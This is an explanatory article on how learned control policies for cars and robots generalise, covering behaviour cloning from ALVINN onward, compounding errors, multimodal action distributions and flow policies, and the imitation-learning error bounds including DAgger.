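# How learned control policies generalise from examples and handle edge cases

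## Learned control policies and the situations they meet

A learned control policy is a rule that turns what a machine observes into its next action. A computer fits the rule to examples or trials. Such policies steer cars, move robot arms and play video games. Engineers use learning because writing a controller by hand is laborious. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a hand-built controller needs one program to extract the relevant features from camera images and another to map those features to motor commands, and both are hard to write. Training covers only some of the situations a policy will meet, so the policy's usefulness depends heavily on what it does in the rest.

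### Observation, action and next state

A policy works in a loop. At each time step the agent (the robot, vehicle or game character) receives an observation, the policy selects an action, and the world moves to a new state, which produces the next observation. The state is everything about the world that matters to the task, and the observation is the part of it that the sensors capture. For a car keeping its lane, the state includes its position, heading and speed, the grip of the road and the traffic nearby, while the observation may be a single camera image and the action a steering angle. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, organises the field around this loop because a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations it uses for later decisions.

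A policy π gives the probability π(a | o) of each action a after an observation o, though some policies always return the same action for the same observation. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A rollout is a run that produces a trajectory. The horizon H is the number of decisions in the task. For example, if a car steers ten times a second for ten minutes, H is 6,000.

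Some training methods also use a reward, a number given after each step that measures how well the policy is doing. These methods train the policy to achieve a high return, which is the sum of its rewards. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ at 0.9, an endless series of rewards of 1 adds up to 10, and a crash a hundred steps ahead hardly affects the total.

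### Training from examples and training by trial

Behaviour cloning treats control as predicting what an expert would do. While an expert performs the task, a recorder stores each observation with the action the expert took. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters until its outputs are close to the expert's actions. For steering, the usual measure is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles, averaged over all the recorded pairs. The algorithm repeatedly makes the small parameter change that lowers this average fastest. Behaviour cloning needs no reward, and the policy never has to act during training. However, the policy copies the expert's faults, and Santana points out that human demonstrators hesitate and overshoot turns.

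Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. A lane-keeping car might earn one point for every step it spends between the lines. Early in training it would leave the road repeatedly, which is a strong reason to train it in a simulator. Because the policy's own actions generate the data, the data include the consequences of its mistakes. The difficult part is designing a reward that captures the task. In the lane-keeping example, a car parked between the lines would earn as many points as a moving one.

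### ALVINN and the careful driver

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early real example of a lane-keeping car, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes the first version, a small neural network that learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than from a human driver. Each image was paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new generated images, the network chose a curve within two steps of the correct one, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

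By 1990, live human driving had replaced the generated images as training data. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van at about four miles per hour for roughly five minutes. Each camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, was an input, and the person's steering direction at that moment was the target, a method called behaviour cloning.

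Training on a human's driving had a flaw that Pomerleau had foreseen in 1988. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the data contained almost no images from a van that had drifted towards the edge, and almost no examples of the steering that would bring it back. Hundreds of near-identical images from a long straight stretch could also overwrite what the network had learned about curves.

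Pomerleau used software to generate the mistakes missing from the training data. In the 1991 version, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the software shifted every image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right. Each shifted image showed the road as it would look from a position the van had not occupied, and the software altered the steering target to match. A store of 200 recent images kept curves in the training set during straight stretches. The trained network drove at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road that it had not met in training. But the method covers only the errors its designer foresaw, which were sideways displacements and, in the 1990 version, rotations of up to six degrees. A simple formula, not a human driver, provides the correction for each.

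### Why accurate predictions can go with bad driving

Developers usually test a cloned policy on held-out examples, which are recordings kept out of training. The error they measure is an average over observations produced by the expert's driving. In a rollout, the policy's own driving produces the observations, which begin to differ from the expert's at the first mistake. A car that points one degree away from its lane at 20 metres per second drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second, so with 90 centimetres to spare it crosses the line in under three seconds. On a held-out recording, the same mistake doesn't affect the next image, which still comes from where the human driver was. Errors that lead to further errors in a rollout are called compounding errors. How they grow with the horizon is a mathematical question, as is the benefit of DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert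 labels the states the policy reaches.

Held-out error can be a poor guide to how well a model drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer through a simulated city and compared each one's prediction error with the share of trips it completed. Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation in an unfamiliar town had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.77 when the held-out images also came from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to either side. This fits Pomerleau's diagnosis, because the error score was more informative when it included views away from the expert's line. Of two models with similar prediction error, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or took the wrong direction.

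Better error scores help somewhat. Codevilla and colleagues reasoned that random errors partly cancel while a steady bias to one side ends in a crash, but a score that added up errors over successive steps predicted success no better than plain absolute error. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converts predicted steering, throttle and braking into the path the car would follow, and errors in that path matched driving success better than errors in the separate commands. But a model with lower error can still be the worse driver. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that a model trained without artificially disturbed examples made fewer errors on recorded expert driving than their full model, but drove far worse.

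The gap persists in current systems. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of the models planned 86–95% of the turns correctly from positions that a human driver had recorded. When the same models controlled the car in three simulators built from real recordings, they passed only 9–68% of the turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Inside junctions, one model's planned position two seconds ahead was more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of images from the human's positions, and in 12% once the car continued from its own positions.

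However, mistakes do not always compound. In one of the simulators, four policies that passed 33–56% of the turns passed 87–91% of straight stretches of similar length. When a car drifts on a straight road, the policy usually steers it back. Because lane-keeping tolerates mistakes, success at it is weak evidence that a policy can handle harder manoeuvres.

### Five kinds of new situation

To say that a policy generalises can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

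The mildest form of novelty is a new sample from the training distribution. For example, a car drives another kilometre of the same sort of road in the same range of light and weather, and no image exactly repeats one from training. ALVINN handled this kind of novelty when it followed unfamiliar parts of its training road. Held-out error is a fair measure of single predictions on such samples.

Learned policies have more trouble with changed inputs. Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side. An analysis of the network's internal connections showed that it relied heavily on the ditch and had only weak detectors for the road itself. One of Codevilla and colleagues' models completed 19 of 25 trips (76%) in its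 training town in clear weather, but only 1 of 25 (4%) in a second town in rain at sunset. Training details also made a large difference. In another comparison, training with absolute instead of squared error raised success in the second town from 20% to 52%.

These are cases of covariate shift, in which only the images change and the correct steering for any given image stays the same. If the car had quicker steering, the same image would call for a different command. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) makes a similar distinction for robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions. It starts from a base task and sorts each change by whether it affects the image, the meaning of the instruction, the motion required, or a combination of these. For example, a different background may not change the required motion, while a new gripper changes both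 the image and the motion.

A policy's own errors can put the car in an unfamiliar position even when the road, weather and traffic are ordinary. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. This happened only when the car was rotated to one particular side, which differed between models. A sideways shift of five centimetres had almost no effect.

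The same study also tested manufactured mistakes like Pomerleau's. Its researchers retrained the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to make turns. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and a further stage that included states from the model's own driving raised it to 76%. After extra practice with artificial pushes, the model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control version trained for equally long, but the practice did not improve its performance on ordinary turns. The study covers one model, and most of the extra-practice variants were trained only once, but the results suggest that mistakes invented by designers are an imperfect substitute for those a policy makes itself.

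New combinations of familiar parts pose another problem. The car may have met rain and roadworks, but never roadworks in the rain. Ten road layouts, ten kinds of weather and ten traffic patterns are only thirty things to learn, but they make a thousand combinations, so no recording is likely to hold them all. ALVINN had this problem at forks in the road. It could follow either branch alone, but with both in view its output could favour two widely different directions, and the steering oscillated between them. Pomerleau did combine two separately learned skills, road following and obstacle avoidance, but each had its own network, and a hand-written rule gave control to the obstacle network whenever it called for a sharp turn. This does not show whether a single policy can recombine skills without such a rule.

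Rare events, such as a load falling from the lorry ahead, may belong to the distribution that the training data sample, but the sample can be too small to include them. Ten thousand kilometres of recordings will probably contain no instance of an event that happens once in a hundred thousand kilometres, and even if they do, it will barely change the average error. Pomerleau (1992) judged in his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, that artificial images of rare situations were crucial for reliable driving. Learned policies still have trouble with rare events. In a 2026 test that Gao and colleagues cite, with 28 kinds of staged safety event, the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a planner with hand-written rules in 81%.

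Real failures often combine these kinds. For example, low sun can spoil the image and cause the car to drift off its line towards a broken-down van. Gao, Gautam and colleagues observe that when changes occur together, it is difficult to identify what a robot needs to adapt to.

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of this range. A theorem about imitation errors applies to every policy that meets its assumptions, but it does not establish whether a particular car meets them. Simulators are the best tool for finding causes because they can repeat a drive thousands of times with one thing changed, though only within the physics and scenery their programmers built. Trials on real robots include the friction and sensor noise that simulators get wrong, but there are usually too few trials to catch a rare event. Given enough driving, rare-event statistics can put an upper limit on how often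 failures occur. They do not explain the failures, and the limit may no longer hold after the software or roads change. The public record of driverless cars includes real consequences, but it concerns whole systems on routes that companies chose, so a low crash rate does not show how much the learned policy contributed. Experiments with people can test whether humans cope better with the same unfamiliar task, but cannot easily remove the effect of their years of other experience.

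## Policies as probability distributions over actions

For any observation o, the probabilities π(a | o) of all possible actions a add up to 1. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, π(a | o) is a density, and the area under its curve between two angles is the probability of steering between them. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. In practice, a neural network takes the observation and outputs numbers that determine the distribution's shape. Engineers choose the family of possible shapes before training, and this choice limits what the policy can learn from demonstrations that disagree.

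### Softmax, Gaussian and mixture policies

For a game with a few buttons, the network outputs a score sᵢ for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | o) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for left, straight and right become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Softmax also works for a robot arm if the designer divides each joint's range into bins. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text), works this way. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) explains that OpenVLA treats each bin as a token, like a word in a vocabulary, and predicts the tokens one after another. The probability of a two-part action is then p(c₁ | o) × p(c₂ | o, c₁), so the second joint's movement can depend on the first's. Binning limits resolution to the width of a bin, which is 0.7 degrees if, for example, 256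 bins cover 180 degrees.

A Gaussian policy needs no bins. The network outputs a mean μ(o) and sometimes a width σ, and the density is the familiar bell curve:

π(a | o) = exp(−(a − μ(o))² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

Most reinforcement learning for robots uses Gaussian policies, according to *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). A Gaussian distribution has only one peak. A mixture policy is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, π(a | o) = Σₖ wₖ(o) N(a; μₖ(o), σₖ²), where N is the Gaussian density and the weights wₖ sum to 1. It can therefore represent an action distribution with several separate peaks, called a multimodal distribution.

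### Log-loss and the obstacle

Developers usually fit these distributions to demonstrations by minimising log-loss, also known as negative log-likelihood. For N recorded pairs of observation and action it is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

An expert action that the policy gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the training loss, while one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training strongly discourages the policy from ruling out anything an expert did. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that, with unlimited data, this training amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The divergence is zero only when the policy chooses each action as often as the experts do.

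For a Gaussian with fixed standard deviation σ, log-loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. A developer who trains a policy on squared error therefore in effect assumes that the distribution of right actions has a single peak.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of an empty road. From the same camera image, half the demonstrators steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. If the policy predicts p, its average squared error is ½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1. This is smallest at p = 0, which takes the car straight into the obstacle. A policy that always steers right would avoid the obstacle, but its average squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the policy that drives straight.

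When the examples are split evenly between −1 and +1, letting the Gaussian learn its own width does not help. Log-loss is lowest with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the most likely action is still straight ahead. If the obstacle blocks every angle between −0.5 and 0.5, a random draw hits it 38% of the time. Minimising absolute error is also unreliable, because every prediction from −1 to +1 has the same error when the split is even. With a 60/40 split, the best prediction is the majority's side. A mixture with narrow peaks at −1 and +1 almost never hits the obstacle, and neither does a softmax over left, straight and right, which learns probabilities of ½, 0 and ½.

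### Diffusion and flow policies

A mixture needs a fixed number of peaks, and binning is clumsy when an action has many dimensions. Diffusion and flow policies avoid both problems by turning random noise into an action over several learned steps. Diffusion policies learn to remove noise gradually, and flow policies learn a velocity that carries noise towards an action. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) describes flow matching, the usual training method for flow policies, as now the dominant approach in vision-language-action models.

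To train a flow policy, the algorithm takes a demonstrated action a, draws noise z from a standard Gaussian, and picks a time τ between 0 and 1. It then forms the interpolant, a point on the straight line between them:

x = (1 − τ)z + τa

The velocity along this line is a − z, and the network v learns to predict it from the point x, the time τ and the observation o. The loss is the average of ‖v(x, τ, o) − (a − z)‖². To produce an action, the policy sets x to fresh noise and takes n steps of size 1/n, each time replacing x with x + v(x, τ, o)/n.

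The policy doesn't steer into the obstacle, even though this loss is also a squared error. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) explains that training does average the velocities, but the starting noise is an extra input, and different starting points lead to different actions. In the obstacle example, an ideally trained policy that starts from a noise value of 0.5 and takes four steps moves to 0.38, 0.31, 0.42 and finally 1.00, a swerve to the right. Starting from −0.5 gives the mirror image, a swerve to the left.

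The number of sampling steps matters. At the start, x is pure noise and contains no information about which side the demonstrator took, so the ideal velocity points towards the average action. If the policy covers the whole distance in one step, it lands exactly on 0 and hits the obstacle. One-step sampling from an ideal flow policy therefore produces the same action as squared-error regression.

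A flow policy can produce actions without calculating their probability density, π(a | o). Reinforcement learning algorithms that need this density have to trace an action back to the noise it came from and correct for how much the policy's steps stretched or squeezed the space around it. This is possible only if the steps are reversible.

### Action chunks

A policy with two peaks, one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right, could steer left, then right, then left again if it draws a new action at every step. If both sides were equally likely and the draws were independent, the chance that ten draws all agreed would be 1 in 512. The draws are not independent, because the first swerve changes the view and makes the same side more likely. Even so, ALVINN's steering did oscillate at forks in the road.

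Action chunks reduce this problem. The policy samples a short sequence of k actions from a distribution over sequences, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy predicts again. Chunks also reduce computation. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a robot policy with 552 billion parameters. Its large image-and-language network runs once per chunk, and a separate part of the model then turns noise into a chunk in four flow steps. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, the policy predicts 16 commands and executes eight before predicting again.

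The drawback is that the robot cannot adjust the commands within a chunk to anything that happens after the observation. At ten commands a second, a robot that executes eight in a row goes 0.8 seconds without using a new observation. Chunking can also limit how fast errors grow under some conditions, though showing this requires a mathematical proof.

### When acting at random is the best policy

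If the observation contains the complete state, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any other policy, so randomness brings no benefit. This is no longer guaranteed when the observation omits part of the state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved this using a problem with two actions and two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns R is different in each state.

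A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, and here that observation is the same at every step. If the policy always takes the same action, it earns R at most once and loses R at every later step. With R at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, its return is at best −8. Tossing a coin at each step gives a return of 0 on average. An agent with enough memory to alternate between the actions gets at least 8, and one that could see the state would get 10. Choosing at random is therefore much worse than using memory. However, Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, called methods that use memory to estimate the hidden state "notoriously expensive".

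The hidden information can also be a fact about the environment that training leaves uncertain. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) built a task in which an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must guess which of ten labels it has. A wrong guess loses one point, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, for up to 20 steps. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 10,000 pictures, for which the best policy is to name the right label at once. The agent mislabelled some new pictures, and then repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two other policies did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

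Elimination is the best strategy, but it needs memory. Ghosh and colleagues derived that a memoryless policy minimises the expected number of wrong guesses by giving each label a probability proportional to the square root of the agent's belief in it. This follows because a policy that gives probability q to the correct label makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average. If the agent is 90% sure of "shirt" and 10% sure of "coat", it should guess "shirt" 75% of the time. It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 2 for always guessing "shirt" and 0.1 for elimination.

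Ghosh and colleagues proved that general-purpose methods that add the same amount of randomness everywhere can do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount depends on what the agent doesn't know. For example, an agent should walk straight through a maze like those in training and explore at random only in an unfamiliar one. They also constructed a case with two equally likely environments and two switches. The first switch gives a reward of 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, the second does the reverse, and doing nothing gives 0. Either switch loses half a point on average, so a memoryless agent should do nothing, although an agent that knew its environment would press the switch with the positive reward. Similarly, slowing down for an unidentified object on the road can be sensible even if a driver who knew what it was would either stop or carry on, so demonstrators who can see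 what the object is will not provide examples of slowing down.

The case for trying another action after a failure is weaker on a road than in the guessing task. A wrong answer in the guessing task does little harm and rules out a label, but the first wrong action while driving can cause a crash.

Random actions also help a policy discover behaviour that earns more reward during reinforcement learning. After training, they can make a robot less steady. Wang and colleagues froze a trained flow policy and trained a small network to choose its starting noise, which made the controller deterministic. It earned higher returns than the original policy on all six simulated tasks, for example 222.5 against 196.6 for a humanoid. The small network also learned from reward, so removing the randomness accounts for only part of the gain.

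### What the probabilities mean

In behaviour cloning with log-loss, π(a | o) is an estimate of how often the demonstrators took action a after observation o. In reinforcement learning, it reflects which actions led to high returns, plus any exploration bonus the designer added. For a flow policy, it is the share of noise samples that the flow maps to action a.

The probabilities a policy gives to actions don't measure confidence that those actions are right. At the obstacle, the policy gives steering left a probability of ½, although left is certainly safe. If every demonstrator cuts the same corner dangerously, the policy gives that mistake a probability near 1. In the guessing task, the best memoryless policy gives "shirt" a probability of 0.75 when the agent's belief is 0.9.

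A spread-out distribution can come from variation among the experts (aleatoric uncertainty) or from missing data (epistemic uncertainty). Datres and colleagues list three sources of variation: experts may have different styles, several choices may be equally good, or the experts may have responded to something that the observation leaves out. The third source is dangerous. If the demonstrators chose their side of the obstacle according to oncoming traffic that the camera missed, the recorded frequencies would still be half and half, but a policy that copied them would choose the wrong side half of the time.

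More demonstrations of the same scene reduce ignorance by giving a more precise estimate of how often each action is chosen, but they don't remove the variation in those choices. The probabilities may not reflect ignorance, because softmax outputs add up to 1 for any image, and a network can give 0.99 to an action in a scene unlike anything in its training.

Training several policies on different samples of the same data, as Ghosh and colleagues did with sets of four, can help show whether an even split between left and right comes from variation among the experts or from data that don't determine the choice. If every policy gives ½ to each action, the experts varied. If two policies give left a probability of 1 and the other two give right a probability of 1, the average is still ½ for each action, but the data don't determine which to choose. Some detectors of unfamiliar situations rely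 on this kind of disagreement. However, policies with the same design and overlapping data can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Whether robot policies need several peaks

The obstacle example is the standard argument for diffusion and flow policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested whether this argument explains their success in practice. It compared flow policies with squared-error regression on 28 common behaviour-cloning benchmarks, with inputs ranging from exact object positions to camera images, 3D point clouds and written instructions. Earlier comparisons often gave the flow policy a more modern network. This one used the same networks for both, and turned each network into a regression policy by fixing its noise and time inputs at zero.

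With the networks matched, flow and regression performed similarly on most tasks. Flow was ahead by more than 5% on only a handful, mainly tasks that demand high precision, such as inserting one part into another. The choice of network affected performance much more than the choice between flow and regression.

They then looked for separate peaks directly. In each state, they drew 64 actions from a flow policy and had the robot execute the average. If the policy had learned to pass an obstacle on either side, averaging should have made it fail badly. On Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, success fell only from 97% to 95%. It fell from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task. Plots of the sampled actions showed a single cluster even in states chosen because they were ambiguous, such as the point in Push-T where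 going left and going right are equally good.

To remove the variation from the data, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations of Tool-Hang with runs of a flow policy whose noise was fixed at zero, so that the same observation always led to the same action. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the human demonstrations. They conclude that hidden variation cannot explain the whole advantage, which seems right. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so human variation may account for a good part of the advantage, though the new demonstrations probably differed from the human ones in other ways.

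One experiment tested what explains flow's advantage over regression, using a two-step policy that does not try to learn a distribution. The network first predicts an action from the observation, as in ordinary regression. It then predicts the action again from the observation and a rough version of the action. During training, the rough version is 90% demonstrated action and 10% noise. In use, it is the network's own first prediction scaled by 0.9, with no noise. This policy matched flow on the difficult tasks. On LIBERO's long tasks it scored 82.2%, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Training with noise but only one step did no better than regression, and two steps without noise did worse.

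Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow policies to repeated correction of the action, combined with training noise that teaches the network to correct imperfect first attempts. The regression, flow and two-step policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, but in states slightly off the demonstrated path, the flow and two-step policies stayed closer to the kinds of action that experts took in nearby states. Pan and colleagues say they don't know why. If their explanation of the advantage is right, it has more to do with behaviour in unfamiliar states than with choosing between alternatives such as left and right.

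Sujit and colleagues found similar results when they ran six vision-language-action models and a smaller baseline with the usual four to ten flow steps and again with only one. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed equivalent performance, four showed better performance with several steps, two showed better performance with one, and seven were inconclusive. Since one ideal step gives the average action, the average must usually be good enough on these benchmarks. Results varied more on real tasks. One model, π0.5, closed an oven door in 87 of 100 trials with ten steps and 74 with one, but its total successes across four tasks were almost the same with either setting.

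Averaging does so little harm partly because the benchmarks rarely contain the obstacle problem. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct kinds of action chunk follow similar observations, and found averages of 1.01 for LIBERO and 1.07 for Push-T with chunks of ten actions. Pan and colleagues suggest that there are too few demonstrations for two conflicting actions to appear at nearly identical observations. Regression can then fit a left turn to one image and a right turn to a slightly different one. This is risky, because a policy that changes continuously from −1 to +1 between two images must output 0 somewhere in between.

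Regression fails badly when examples really do conflict. Datres and colleagues designed four navigation tasks with between two and 16 valid routes from the same starting image, and a regression policy scored 0% on all of them. It also scored 0% with a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Another policy learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time, so the robot needed to commit to a valid grasp but didn't need to know both. Covering every peak of the distribution is not enough either. On the two tasks with 16 routes, policies that covered nearly all of them succeeded only 37–52% of the time. A smooth map from noise to actions has to pass through the gaps between routes, so it maps some of the noise to actions in those gaps.

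Jia and colleagues argue that a policy needs an action distribution with several peaks only at certain moments in a task. Their MARS policy starts from a blend of noise and the robot's recent actions, (1 − w) × recent actions + w × noise, where a small network sets the weight w for each dimension of the action. At a junction, w rises and the policy takes more flow steps. On a stretch with one sensible path, w falls and the policy may need only one step. They tested MARS on eight simulated and four real tasks. On the real tasks, its average success rate was 16.67% higher than that of ordinary flow matching, and it needed about 5 milliseconds per prediction instead of 28. In the navigation task, a deterministic policy often got stuck near an obstacle. However, they built conflicting examples into several of the tasks, for instance by recording 100 grasps of a cup by its rim and 100 by its handle.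 The results are therefore good evidence that modelling several peaks helps when the data contains them, but not that ordinary robot data often contains them.

Two other comparisons favour flow. In *ContextFlow* (2026), a robot policy that learns a new task from demonstrations supplied at the time of use succeeded 73.5% of the time with flow matching and 58% with regression. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) kept the rest of the network identical on a box-closing task and found that flow was much more robust than regression to changes in the environment. Repeated correction would explain both results as well as separate peaks would.

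A policy with several peaks also keeps alternative behaviours available for later use. If someone blocks the left side of the obstacle, a policy that has learned only the left route has no alternative. Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026), in *Beyond Noise Steering*, adapt a frozen policy to new tasks partly by learning which starting noise to give it, since the noise influences which behaviour the policy produces. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) treats preserving distinct behaviours as a goal in its own right when reinforcement learning improves a cloned policy.

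Multimodal action distributions may be most likely in pretraining on many tasks at once, where different people, robots and goals can lead to different actions in similar scenes. Pan and colleagues accept that policies that model a distribution suit this setting, but they leave open how much multimodality it contains. Their multi-task test does not settle the question because it adapted π0, which had already been pretrained at large scale with flow matching. Datres and colleagues also leave open whether the action distributions in large real-robot datasets have as few peaks as those in the simulated benchmarks.

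## Mathematical results on how imitation errors grow

Since 2010, theorists have worked out how much compounding errors can reduce a cloned policy's performance over a task of H steps. Their results depend on their assumptions, and range from a loss that does not grow with H to one that grows exponentially.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the classical result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each step of a task has a loss between 0, if the step went well, and 1, if it failed completely. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. Held-out demonstrations give an estimate of ε.

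*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) reproduces the proof, and its logic is short. Until the first disagreement, the policy visits the same states as the expert. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is εH. After a disagreement, the proof assumes the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1, so one disagreement costs at most H. Multiplying the two gives

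J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εH²

where J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert.

Suppose a policy has the same independent chance of a mistake, ε = 0.001, at each of H = 100 steps. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the policy can't recover from a mistake, so that step and all later ones are lost, it loses 4.9 steps on average. If it recovers immediately, it loses 0.1 steps on average. Doubling the horizon to 200 steps raises the average loss to 18.8 steps without recovery, nearly four times as much, and to 0.2 steps with immediate recovery.

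The bound itself allows a loss of 10 steps, because it also covers errors concentrated at the start. For example, suppose the only difficult decision is a fork at the first step. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of taking the wrong branch. A wrong branch loses all 100 steps, so the average loss is exactly 10. Because this example reaches the bound, the bound can't be lowered without adding an assumption.

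The bound is uninformative on long tasks. For a ten-minute drive with 6,000 steering decisions and ε still at 0.001, εH² is 36,000, but the car can lose at most 6,000 steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore states the bound as the smaller of H and εH². The car would lose about 5,000 steps if it never recovered from its first mistake, and about six if it corrected each mistake immediately. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends treating H as the time over which one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the task. On a straight road, where the policy usually steers a drifting car back, that time may be only a second or two.

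### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and Bagnell's paper also proposed remedies, one of which is to train a separate policy for each step of the task. The first policy learns from the expert's decisions at the first step, then controls that step in new runs. The expert takes over at the second step, and those decisions train the second policy, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will meet, including those that follow earlier policies' mistakes. But a ten-minute drive at ten steps per second would need 6,000 policies.

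Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, achieved a similar effect with a single policy. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
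4. Add these new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the simplest form of this procedure, the policy controls the whole run in step 2 and the expert only labels it. The developer can instead let the expert take some actions in early rounds, when the policy is still poor and would otherwise reach many irrelevant states.

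DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability, written u. This is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεH + a constant

Here ε instead means the lowest average error that any one policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the states collected, including those reached through mistakes.

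A step-by-step comparison reduces the factor H² to H. It uses runs in which the learned policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who makes a single decision. The policy and the expert disagree on that decision with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes H such changes, so the total increase is at most uεH.

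If ε is 0.001 and H is 100, this term is 0.1 steps when u is 1, and 0.5 when the expert needs five steps to recover. If a wrong action ruins the whole task, u is 100 and the term is 10, the same as for cloning. A mistake that makes a car drift half a metre in its lane has a small u, and one that sends it off a cliff has a large u. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proved that in the worst case, an algorithm that can query the expert does no better than behaviour cloning. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because in the worst case u grows in proportion to H.

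Cloning can also have a linear bound if the demonstrations include the states the policy will reach. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) derives a bound of CuεH for plain cloning, where C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the expert does. If C is 5 and u is 1, the running example loses at most 0.5 steps. If the policy reaches a state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies. Pomerleau's example is close to this case because the careful driver almost never came near the edge of the road.

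DAgger's guarantee has several limitations. The states that follow mistakes may be hard to learn, which would make ε larger than it was on the expert's states. According to Bagnell, either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies performs well. The proof also assumes a training loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which linear models can have and deep neural networks generally do not. The number of rounds required is roughly proportional to uH, or about 500 for a 100-step task with u at 5.

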